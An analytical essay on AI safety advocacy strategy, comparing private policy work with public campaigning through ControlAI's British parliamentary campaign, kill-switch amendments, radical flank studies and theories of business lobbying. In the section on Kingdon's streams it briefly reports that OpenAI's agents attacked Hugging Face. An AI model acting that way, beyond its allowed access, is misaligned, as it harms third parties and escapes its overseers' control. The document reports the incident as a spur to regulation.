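The other argument for organising voters is that technology leaders are putting large sums into elections. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that technology leaders including Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman put $50 million into Leading the Future. It is a *super PAC*, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, doubts that a persuasive argument can ever match such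 resources. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says safety advocates need allies with large constituencies of their own.

He is probably right that a few advisers can't outspend the industry. But Leading the Future is spending its money on elections, copying what the cryptocurrency industry did in 2024, so voters will already have seen the companies' advertisements when campaigners come to them about AI.

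### Keeping a rule once it exists

A mandate may matter most after a rule has passed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and with testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay the Act. Campaigners conclude that a little-noticed rule will have few defenders when a new government arrives.

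Green-Lowe blames Biden's order for some of the trouble that followed. He argues that the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because a company could have reported that its model seemed dangerous and released it anyway. Real protection required further laws, he says, and the order made those harder to pass by going around Congress. He advises advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties and to accept it when legislators say no. One of his readers still thought the order was worthwhile because a company that must report bad results has a reason to avoid them.

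Some campaigners cite Britain's Online Safety Act, which regulates harmful content on internet platforms, as a law that has survived because voters support it. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament rejected repeal and the government spent 2026 making the law stricter. Child safety has support in several parties, and parents are reminded of it whenever a child picks up a phone. When a frontier AI law works, its supporters have no such visible reminder of why it matters. The petition also shows that public attention mobilizes a law's opponents as well as its supporters.

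### Extinction, or children and jobs

People who agree that AI policy needs voters disagree about what to tell them. Alfour and Soares start with extinction, which lets them say what they believe and shows the audience why the law has to be strict. But attendance is a problem, with Transformer estimating that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came to a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Experts in the field had seen part of the problem earlier. A common complaint in the interviews collected in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) was that the movement relied too much on theoretical argument.

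Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, tested the messages in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, and extinction scored lowest at 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. These results should worry anyone planning a march, which depends on strangers giving up a Saturday. They matter less to Alfour's briefings, because he only needs a lawmaker to listen for half an hour.

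John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worked in television and video before AI. His main concern is extinction, but he told Transformer that campaigners should "take side roads" to reach the subject, through people's worries about their children or a nearby data centre. McCoy calls such worries symptoms, and he thinks the disease is that a few billionaires are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody. If he is right, a woman angry about the data centre behind her child's school is already close to asking who will control superintelligence.

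There is little evidence that people take that next step. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. So talking about extinction needn't distract people from jobs, but nobody in this debate has shown that discussing job losses makes people worry about extinction. Meanwhile, politicians have responded to the complaints they hear. TIME reports growing calls from both parties, and from Trump himself, for technology companies to pay their "fair share" of utility costs. Paying those costs would not stop a company from training the same model.

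Campaigning on a secondary worry can also look insincere. When ControlAI ran a campaign against deepfakes, a critic told Alfour that it exaggerated the harm and was really meant to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading, though he has since concentrated on superintelligence. *AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This* quotes a reader who accepted that survival may be an unsexy message but said it was still what they cared about.

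Frightening people about AI may provoke violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate warnings produced no comparable wave of attacks on oil executives. That is plausible, but some people will hear the warnings without getting involved in organising, and organisers can't choose who they are.

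### One demand or many allies

PauseAI US tries to attract many members without losing control of its agenda. Felix de Simone, its organising director, told Transformer that people can join because of any worry about AI, provided they agree with the group's solutions. This partly answers Leicht's prediction that newcomers will change what a movement asks for. Elmore's version of the demand also avoids the problem Leicht found in a pause at the level of GPT-4. She wants frontier development to stop everywhere until it is safe to continue, and that demand doesn't go out of date when new models are released.

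But a pause is a very large demand. It requires rival governments to agree, and it leaves open who decides when the danger has passed. Elmore admits that if researchers keep finding better training methods during the pause, AI could improve suddenly when it ends. Parents who want safer chatbots, or unions that want a say over automation, may also see no reason to support such a large demand.

A coalition would work with existing groups such as unions and churches, which already have members and meeting rooms and will still exist after news coverage fades. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, founded in 2026, signed up two unions with about 1,000 members each. That is many more people than came to the San Francisco protest, but a union's joining doesn't mean that its members will do anything about AI.

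Allies also bring their own beliefs. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI evaluations, told Transformer that AI safety people would be outnumbered by passionate allies with a bad understanding of the situation, citing the dispute over data centres' water use. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks specialists underestimate the public. She says climate groups disagree about nearly everything, but they all want to slow global warming. She suggests that AI groups meet regularly to look for a similar shared goal, though she isn't sure they would find one.

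In *As the US Midterms Approach*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) want organisers to move beyond data centres and mobilise people against industry capture and corporate favouritism, which they see in Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. They say candidates of either party could take up this issue. A Republican would have to campaign against an order from their own party's president to do so.

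Coalitions built on distrust of corporations may therefore lean left, and a reader of Transformer objected that a purely left-wing movement won't sway a right-wing administration. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* treats ideological discomfort as unavoidable in a broad movement. In *The Current AI Strategic Landscape*, a veteran campaigner on inequality and emissions expects a contest of people and experts against corporations and governments to be slow at best. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British abolitionists, who changed minds quickly, but Parliament didn't ban the slave trade until 1807, twenty years after they formed their committee.

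### Who is entitled to decide

Some people would want public involvement even if it produced no better laws. They believe that people who may lose their jobs or their lives to AI have a claim to decide how much of that risk to accept, and that even a competent adviser who decides for them takes away a choice that is theirs. They see consent as part of what makes a policy legitimate, whatever else the policy achieves.

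Democratic theory offers some tests of when private decisions wrong the public. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if it depends on keeping its principle secret. Much quiet work passes this test easily, and CeSIA could have announced its question about whistleblowers without losing anything. A plan to keep AI from becoming an election issue because voters would choose badly looks worse, although Leicht has at least published his reasons. The political theorist Dennis Thompson allows secrets if officials publicly defend the decision to keep them. That seems right for AI, because some test results could help a terrorist, and the public can debate a rule for withholding such results without seeing them.

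Beyond openness, theorists of deliberation want citizens to hear reasons and respond to them, sometimes through *sortition*, the random selection of ordinary people to study an issue. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, finds this approach insufficient and argues for paying attention to enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A union can return a year later to ask what the minister did, but an assembly that disbands after reporting can't.

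Outsiders don't always pass these tests either. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* criticises one well-known AI forecast for treating the public as a population that elites protect, and another for treating it as an audience to mobilise. The second criticism applies to any campaign that picks the message most likely to make people angry and then presents their signatures as consent to something else, such as treating a father's signature on a petition about chatbots as agreement to a worldwide pause.

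Leicht replies that elected officials may act first and face the voters' judgement later. Most law works this way; governments don't hold referendums on how to certify aircraft, for example. Ministers have also been elected, unlike CeSIA and PauseAI. And officials who waited for a full public debate on every urgent danger would fail the people they represent.

His reply holds only if voters can see what officials did and an election comes while they can still change it. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is a fair test of both conditions. Its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027, three months after the midterms, and Americans next vote for Congress and president in November 2028. That delay is ordinary if the government publishes its decisions and a later government can reverse them.

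Some decisions can't be reversed. If officials let a company build a system that escapes human control, nobody may be able to judge them afterward. Leicht could answer that this is why officials should act before the public is ready. That is a good argument for precautions, since a later Congress can repeal a testing requirement that turned out to be pointless, but a weak one for accepting the risk. Some precautions are also hard to undo, such as a treaty that gives inspectors wide powers, and the case for asking the public first is stronger for those.

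People outside the United States can't vote on American policy. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that he doesn't expect a solution to benefit him if people like him have no voice in it. Neither Leicht's reply nor a campaign that organises only American voters would give him one. His own government would have to speak for him in an international forum, and that would help only if powerful countries listened.

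Delaying the public's judgement shuts out people who can vote if somebody uses the time to make that judgement harder. Leicht's idea of using political money to keep some AI issues out of campaigns comes close to this, because voters would have to judge officials in an election where candidates avoided those issues.

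## Strategies that combine outside pressure and inside work

Most of the groups in this dispute use both strategies to some extent. CeSIA sends private memos to ministries, but Charbel-Raphael also started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal. ControlAI campaigns in public and has briefed the British prime minister's office. When Charbel-Raphael listed decisions that he credited to insiders, a colleague objected that outside pressure might have made the insiders' work possible. He partly agreed, saying that coverage of AI risk in the English-language press had made access easier to get in many cases, but that someone still had to use it.

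On this view, outside pressure makes officials accept that they have to decide something, and insiders supply a text they can adopt. If campaigners win attention without a proposal ready, whoever has one will draft the policy, and that may well be a company. Without outside pressure, an insider with a finished draft can wait years for a minister who has a reason to read it.

### Kingdon's three streams

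The American political scientist John Kingdon gave this idea its best-known form in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, policies and politics develop largely separately, in three "streams". Problems come to officials' notice through disasters, statistics and complaints. Specialists work on policies, often for years before anybody asks for them. Politics changes with elections, new ministers and the national mood. A new problem or a political change can open a "policy window" for a proposal already waiting. Somebody has to bring the three streams together before the window closes, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

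Kingdon also found that presidents and prominent legislators do most to decide which subjects get attention, while civil servants, academics and legislative staff, whom the public rarely sees, do most to decide which solutions are considered. This resembles the division between outsiders and insiders, but it supports outside campaigning less than campaigners might hope. Kingdon's agenda-setters are mostly politicians, and people treated the press as important in only about a quarter of his interviews.

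Britain's 2026 argument over an AI "kill switch" illustrates the streams, beginning with policy. In March a cross-party group of MPs tabled NC12, an amendment to a cyber security bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel had drafted it with help from ControlAI. It would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system that threatened lives, essential services or national security. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, though they could challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment had the support of eleven MPs but not of the government.

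The government still had other plans in mid-July. When peers asked about AI legislation on the 16th, a minister pointed to a forthcoming bill on "regulation for growth" and praised the AI Security Institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Within days, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack supplied the problem, and the politics changed the same month, when Burnham took office and gave his AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. Sobel called the attack an early warning shot and urged the new government to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security. In September, with the cyber bill in the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed another last-resort power to halt a runaway system, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported.

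By then there was a visible problem, a drafted policy and at least two politicians trying to connect them, but the government still rejected the kill switch. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a switch could work only if countries agreed on when and how to use it, but politics was probably the larger obstacle. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government that wanted to lead on AI regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go. Burnham's cabinet committee, announced in November, suggests that the policy window did move AI up the agenda, though OpenAI's runaway agents probably contributed more to that than any campaigner.

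An incident doesn't automatically become a political problem. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that she was astonished by how far she had to scroll through the news to find the Hugging Face attack. Kingdon distinguished a condition, which people put up with, from a problem, which they think somebody should fix. Outside campaigners can help turn a condition into a problem, and they do it best if they have explained the danger before the incident happens.

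### The ladder of political will

While Kingdon describes whole governments, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes Charbel-Raphael's ladder of political will for individual officials. An official is first *aware* that serious people see a big problem, then *convinced* that AI threatens humanity's survival, then *engaged*, meaning that she actively pushes for safety, and finally a *champion*, who keeps pushing when it requires personal sacrifice or when she is alone. Senior policymakers are typically below the lowest rung when Charbel-Raphael first meets them. He guesses that at least a third of those he has met in international forums haven't reached it.

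He distinguishes this process from a second one, in which public attention makes it risky for politicians to do nothing. He thinks both matter and doesn't rank them. Together they suggest that different kinds of work help at different steps. Almost anything can make an official aware of an issue, including a newspaper article, a statement signed by famous scientists or a single briefing. Convincing her takes longer and favours insiders, who can answer her questions in detail. To become engaged, she needs something to do, such as a clause to propose or a question to put to a minister, and somebody has to draft it for her.

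Private work helps least at the last step. A champion may have to defy her party leader or a large employer in her constituency, and voters might protect her from them in a way that another good memo won't. The members of Congress who praised Soares's book in private but not in public seem to have stopped before this step, convinced but unwilling to take the political risk.

Officials can support a measure on AI risk without first accepting the full argument for it. Whoever accepted CeSIA's question about whistleblowers needn't have believed that AI could cause human extinction. Senator Hawley co-sponsored a 2025 bill to make developers test advanced models for loss of control, while his own party's administration was moving in the opposite direction. His old quarrel with technology companies may have motivated him more than any argument about AI, even though the bill makes him look like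 a champion of AI safety. Charbel-Raphael worries that an official who adopts a rule without understanding the reason for it won't be able to defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

He also thinks political will matters after a law has passed. Without more public attention, he says, companies that plainly break the AI Act might face no meaningful penalties, and he points to weak enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers social media. If he is right, insiders still need outsiders after a rule is written, because a regulator needs support when she fines a powerful company.

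### ControlAI's British campaign

Under its Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI drafts policies to prevent superintelligence, explains the danger to everyone with a part in the democratic process, and asks each of them to take a public stance. This request combines inside work with outside pressure. An MP hears the case in a private meeting, and if she agrees, her name goes on a public list that the next MP will see. Andrea Miotti (2026), the group's founder, says much of the approach is about building common knowledge, so that people know that others know about the risk.

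The fullest account of the results comes from lgonza and a co-author, who assessed the campaign in May 2026. ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. Sixteen months later it had held at least 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. Of the signatures, 93 came from Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three of ControlAI's nine to 15 staff did this work.

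About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign, which is a high rate for cold calls. The figure excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting, and there seem to have been quite a few of them. If there were close to 160 meetings, about 78 signatures would have come from briefings and more than 40 would not. Some of those other signatories may have signed because colleagues already had, which is how ControlAI hopes the list will work. Others may have just agreed to a request that sounded reasonable.

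Constituents had a small part in the campaign. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza and the co-author credit those emails with only five to ten signatures. The group's videos and press work may have made some briefings easier, though nobody has measured that. So the campaign is mainly evidence about private meetings that end in a public request, and much weaker evidence about mass pressure.

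The list led to some activity in Parliament. Apart from NC12, ControlAI takes credit for the two Lords debates that Alfour cited. In the debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt named ControlAI as part of an emerging coalition and urged the government to take the lead, and the Conservative peer Baroness Neville-Jones agreed that there was real danger ahead (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The method also seems to work in other countries. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

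### From signatures to a bill

The most ambitious result so far is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI wrote it and used its website to invite MPs to table it. Sobel tabled it on 8 September 2026. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the human authorities in charge. It would also restrict the "precursors" of such systems, punish offenders with fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

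Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The earlier statement had only asked Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Labour had made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without going against her party's programme. Signing the September letter meant backing a ban that her own government opposed. This is the best evidence yet for Alfour's claim that politicians who start with an easy public act will go on to harder ones, although a letter still falls far short of a vote.

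Sobel had introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech but no guaranteed time for debate. The government said that a ban was the wrong approach but that it was "exploring" narrower action on threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The Commons listed the second reading, normally the first real debate on a bill, for Friday 13 November. On such Fridays, if the House hasn't had time to debate a bill, a single MP can block it by calling out "object". Sobel's bill has not become law.

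Charbel-Raphael thinks this approach is fundamentally limited because people with power generally can't sign statements. Ministers have to keep to the government's agreed position, and AI companies meet them far more often than campaigners do. A list of signatures therefore mainly measures support among politicians who aren't making the decision. Those politicians also want different things. Berger told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, which many people who fear superintelligence would not count as success.

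### How it compares with other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author set ControlAI beside eight other British campaigns.

| Campaign | Names gathered | Time taken | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Signed a statement on extinction risk and binding rules |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
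| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backed a referendum on the EU |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed a motion for a climate law |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Joined a group with broad principles |
| Results UK | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joined all-party groups |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 politicians | About 3 years | Signed open letters |
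| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | Signed an online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Made a pledge as voters |

They conclude that ControlAI is among the fastest and most efficient campaigns they found, and that giving it more money would be an excellent use of funds. They are not neutral, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They disclose this, along with the fact that ControlAI supplied some of the data and commented on a draft, and they invite criticism. But they also chose the comparison campaigns and rated how demanding each request was.

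Those ratings matter because the table compares very different acts. A councillor who fills in an online form has done less than an MP who defies the whips over Europe. The assessment rates ControlAI's request as "high", which seems generous for a statement that mostly repeats what scientists have said and Labour had promised.

The ranking also changes if only members of the House of Commons count. ControlAI had about 46, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour signed up MPs at the same rate, with 192 over five and a half years. The People's Pledge signed up 87 in a single year, and the Big Ask averaged nearly 120 a year. In fairness to ControlAI, everybody in Parliament had heard of climate change and the EU, while ControlAI had to begin by explaining what superintelligence was. The People's Pledge also had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. ControlAI's achievement lies much more in getting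 a hearing for a strange idea with a team of three than in winning over MPs quickly.

The Big Ask campaign is the most useful comparison because it ended in a law. Friends of the Earth launched it with the singer Thom Yorke in May 2005 to demand legally binding cuts in Britain's greenhouse gas emissions. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined a wider coalition. In Parliament, 412 MPs signed an early day motion, which is a formal way for MPs to register an opinion, though the Commons hardly ever debates these motions. Eighteen months after the launch, the government announced a climate bill, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

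Friends of the Earth also had a draft bill ready and people who could work inside government. Bryony Worthington, who had campaigned on climate change for the group, joined the official team that drafted the government's bill. David Cameron, who was trying to make the Conservatives look greener, called for a climate law too. That gave Labour a rival to outdo, and the Commons eventually approved the bill by 463 votes to three. It's hard to say how much of this the letters achieved. But a signature that required almost nothing of an MP did help to produce a major law when combined with a large public campaign, a draft bill and competition between the parties. ControlAI has a draft bill, but it has far fewer than 200,000 letter-writers, and neither main party is competing to ban superintelligence.

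### When radicals help moderates

By asking for a ban, ControlAI might make narrower rules look reasonable. That would be a helpful radical flank effect, the opposite of the harm that Leicht fears. The sociologist Herbert Haines found such an effect in the American civil rights movement, where moderate organisations received more money from outside donors in the late 1960s as more militant black groups became prominent.

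*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports the best experiments on this question, two online studies with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and a second group in the same movement, which was radical in some versions. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. A group with radical demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

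In six earlier experiments, published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest actions, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, reduced support for the movement that used them. The same protest might therefore harm the group that staged it and help a more moderate one.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) used surveys of about 1,400 people taken before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which hadn't taken part. The change was small, and the study had no comparison group of people who weren't exposed to the news. A UN climate summit was also under way at the time and could have affected people's views.

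These studies need care when applied to AI because none of them was about it, and Social Change Lab's March 2026 experiment on AI activism varied the harms that people read about, not the protesters' tactics. ControlAI's demand is radical, but its tactics, meetings and letters, are very moderate. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect its bill to make the public more supportive of milder proposals. Ministers might react differently from the public because they negotiate over legislation and can offer a small measure to avoid a large one. The government mentioned narrower measures on the day Sobel presented his bill, but it may have been planning them already.

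Leicht also seems right to doubt that the public would tell AI's radicals from its moderates. Climate change has dozens of well-known organisations, and many British adults could tell Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil, but few could tell PauseAI from ControlAI, or either group from a university researcher who signs the same open letter. Until they can, a disruptive AI protest is more likely to count against everyone who worries about the same risk. Support for a moderate group is also only a first step towards changing policy, and none of these studies measured whether any legislator changed a vote.

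### Can one organisation do both?

Charbel-Raphael feels the tension between outside pressure and inside work. CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because people see it as a serious institution, and he thinks international bodies limit the access of pure advocacy groups. He suggests that organisations specialise, as they do in older policy fields, where some speak inside institutions and others campaign outside them. The campaigners can then be blunt and the insiders discreet without either having to explain the other's behaviour.

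Organisations don't always need to specialise in either outside pressure or inside work. Friends of the Earth, for example, organised the letters while one of its former campaigners helped to write the law. Officials knew where she had come from, but they wanted a workable bill and she knew how to draft one. Combining the two is probably easier once a government has decided to act, because an official who is still undecided has more reason to fear that a frank remark to a campaigner will appear in a press release.

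Separating the organisations helps less if they share a funder. Leicht says some officials in the Trump administration trace the money, and officials who do will treat the two groups as one operation. Many American charities set up a sister organisation for politics anyway, because tax law limits how much a charity that receives tax-deductible gifts may lobby and bars it from supporting candidates. If the link is going to come out, both groups do better to disclose it themselves. An official who knows from the start that a source is partisan can discount its advice, but one who discovers the connection later may discard the advice altogether.

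One of Charbel-Raphael's critics would go further and have insiders explain openly what they believe and why, so that officials trust them because they are right, not because they supply political cover. Such an adviser could say the same thing in a ministry and on television. ControlAI comes close to this, since every politician who agrees to a briefing can find out beforehand that the group wants a ban and will ask for a signature. This openness protects ControlAI from the charge of having a hidden agenda, but it also gives a minister who can't sign anything a good reason to send a junior official instead.

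## Who gets their way when few people are watching

People who work quietly on AI policy hope that officials will listen to experts when voters aren't interested. Technology companies hope so too, because they employ many of the experts. Political scientists have long studied who wins on issues that voters ignore, though mostly in fields far from AI. According to a leading theory, organised business usually wins.

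### Culpepper's theory of quiet politics

The theory comes from Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Culpepper, a political scientist now at Oxford, compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, a subject that bores most voters. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. The four countries ended up with very different rules, and the party in government didn't explain the differences. In each country the managers of large companies got the rules they preferred, even when many politicians opposed them.

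Culpepper argues that politicians have little reason to spend a year mastering takeover law, since it will win them hardly any votes. They therefore rely on people who already understand the subject, most of whom are managers or work for managers. Managers' lobbyists can answer politicians' technical questions, and both politicians and the journalists who cover the subject tend to defer to people who run companies. Managers also get seats on the committees that the government asks to draft new rules. He thinks these advantages matter more than campaign donations.

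*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes one such committee. In 1997 the Dutch Peters Committee, led by a former chief executive, wrote a voluntary code on how companies should be run. Companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange had members on it, but unions didn't. Dutch companies then ignored nearly all of its forty recommendations. Finance scholars treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that managers mainly wanted to keep their takeover defences, and they did. If AI companies ignore a voluntary code, that may likewise be the outcome they wanted.

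If voters start to care, politicians can win votes by mastering the subject, and journalists have a reason to learn the details. Managers still know more than most people, but deferring to them can now lose politicians votes. Culpepper writes in his closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Morgan and Ibsen (2021) give a Swiss example in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned that managers had earned large sums even at companies that were plainly failing. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006. Business groups fought it, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013.

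Safety experts might still do well out of quiet politics, because officials can defer to experts from outside companies. Danish trade unions have long settled labour policy with employers in private. But unlike an AI safety institute, those unions have members who can strike. Their private deals have also failed when the media and rival unions made clear to members who would lose. Experts who negotiate on behalf of people outside the talks risk the same failure.

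### The theory in louder times

Ten years after the book, Culpepper (2021) reviewed in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* how the theory had held up as populist parties grew. Those parties attack experts and elites, and business leaders had relied on their standing as both. Business had also become more divided. Large British exporters wanted to stay in the European Union while many small firms disagreed, so no association could speak for all of them. When David Cameron's government decided to restructure the big banks, each bank fought for its own exemption. AI companies are also divided, for instance on chip exports, and a government can use such divisions.

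Even so, governments and companies kept making backroom deals. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary campaigned loudly on national identity and put punishing taxes on foreign banks, but it kept making quiet arrangements with German carmakers because the economy depended on the carmakers. Donald Trump's administration has behaved rather similarly towards Nvidia, which received permission to sell chips to China after months of private lobbying.

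Companies also win some fights that get a lot of public attention. The attention gives them more opponents, but those opponents still have to win the argument. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Swiss business leaders defeated a proposed inheritance tax by warning that investors would leave. German banks wanted looser EU rules on how much capital they must hold, and got them by persuading small firms and unions that the rules would make credit scarce. British companies tried a similar tactic against Brexit, but their opponents called it "Project Fear" and it failed.

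Public attention restrains companies only if voters hear roughly the same news stories, and Culpepper himself fears that people who follow entirely separate media won't notice when officials ignore them.

### Why the richer side often loses

Unlike Culpepper, who chose his cases for comparison, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) drew theirs at random for *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They sampled organisations from the reports that American lobbying organisations must file, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection, and asked one lobbyist at each which federal issue he or she had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates paid to social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years. They counted everyone who wanted the same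 outcome on an issue as one "side", which gave 214 sides and 2,221 advocates. About 40% of the advocates were government officials.

The researchers then compared each advocate's resources (lobbying budgets, campaign contributions, former officials on the payroll) with its success. Every correlation was below 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The side of an issue with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time. Policy changed on only 41% of the issues. According to its publisher's summary, *Lobbying and Policy Change* finds that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

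Spending by one side often draws spending by the other, which is one reason money is a poor predictor of who wins. When a group looks likely to win, its rivals call in their own allies. For example, the House Democratic whips worked against the China trade bill, while the White House, three former presidents and much of American business worked for it.

Rich and poor groups also end up on the same side. Telephone companies paid for a campaign to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the 1898 war with Spain. They recruited dozens of citizen groups, including some for Mexican Americans, who had especially high long-distance bills. Nobody organised against them, and in May 2000 the House voted to abolish the tax, with two votes against. But the Senate had other priorities, and by the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, so the tax stayed.

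The phone companies were trying to change the law, which is much harder than keeping it. Whether a group was defending existing policy was one of the best predictors of its success. But rich groups may have won some of the earlier fights that shaped existing policy, and a company that likes the current law doesn't need to win further changes. The weak correlations therefore don't prove that money has little influence.

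In American AI policy, the advantage of defending the status quo has mostly belonged to companies that oppose regulation, since Congress has passed no general law on frontier models and they get what they want if it does nothing. But when the Senate considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, supporters of those laws had the advantage, because the laws already existed and their supporters only had to stop a bill.

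One finding that supports quiet work is that sides did better if they had allies in the middle of government, such as committee chairs or department-level officials. Allies at the very top made no systematic difference, often because both sides had some. A small organisation is more likely to befriend a committee chair than a president, though the study also found that businesses had more than twice as many top-level allies as citizen groups did.

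Baumgartner and colleagues say their sample probably undercounts issues settled entirely within agencies, where much AI policy is made. It also includes only issues that someone was already lobbying on, so it would have missed an AI danger that nobody had hired a lobbyist to discuss. A Cato Institute review notes their view that money gets a group into the policy debate even if it doesn't secure victory, and that the problems of the poor never reach the agenda.

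*You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work*, by cainhillier, reports figures from political scientist Christine Mahoney's smaller study of 65 American cases. On issues with no press stories, 40% of lobbyists said they had got everything they wanted, compared with none on issues with 51 or more stories. Big issues attract both reporters and opponents, so the coverage may not have caused the difference. Still, the figures cover lobbyists in general, not only those who worked for companies, and they suggest that anyone with a precise request, including an AI safety group, does better when few people notice it.

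cainhillier also describes a theory that Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed in 2006. They argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research and drafting that overworked staff can't do. On technical subjects the staff may copy the text without checking it. A safety group can offer that kind of help as well as Microsoft can, but Microsoft can offer it to many more offices.

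### Whose preferences become policy

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied voters as well as lobbyists in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

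Middle-income opinion seemed to matter when analysed alone, but its separate effect almost disappeared when the analysis also included affluent people's opinions and interest groups' positions, which each kept a substantial effect. Policy changes happened about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people favoured them, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

The main objection is that people with middle and high incomes usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence on politicians with a statistical model. Omar Bashir used simulations in 2015 to argue that this model could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens, and he pointed out that it explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on just 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the affluent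 got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

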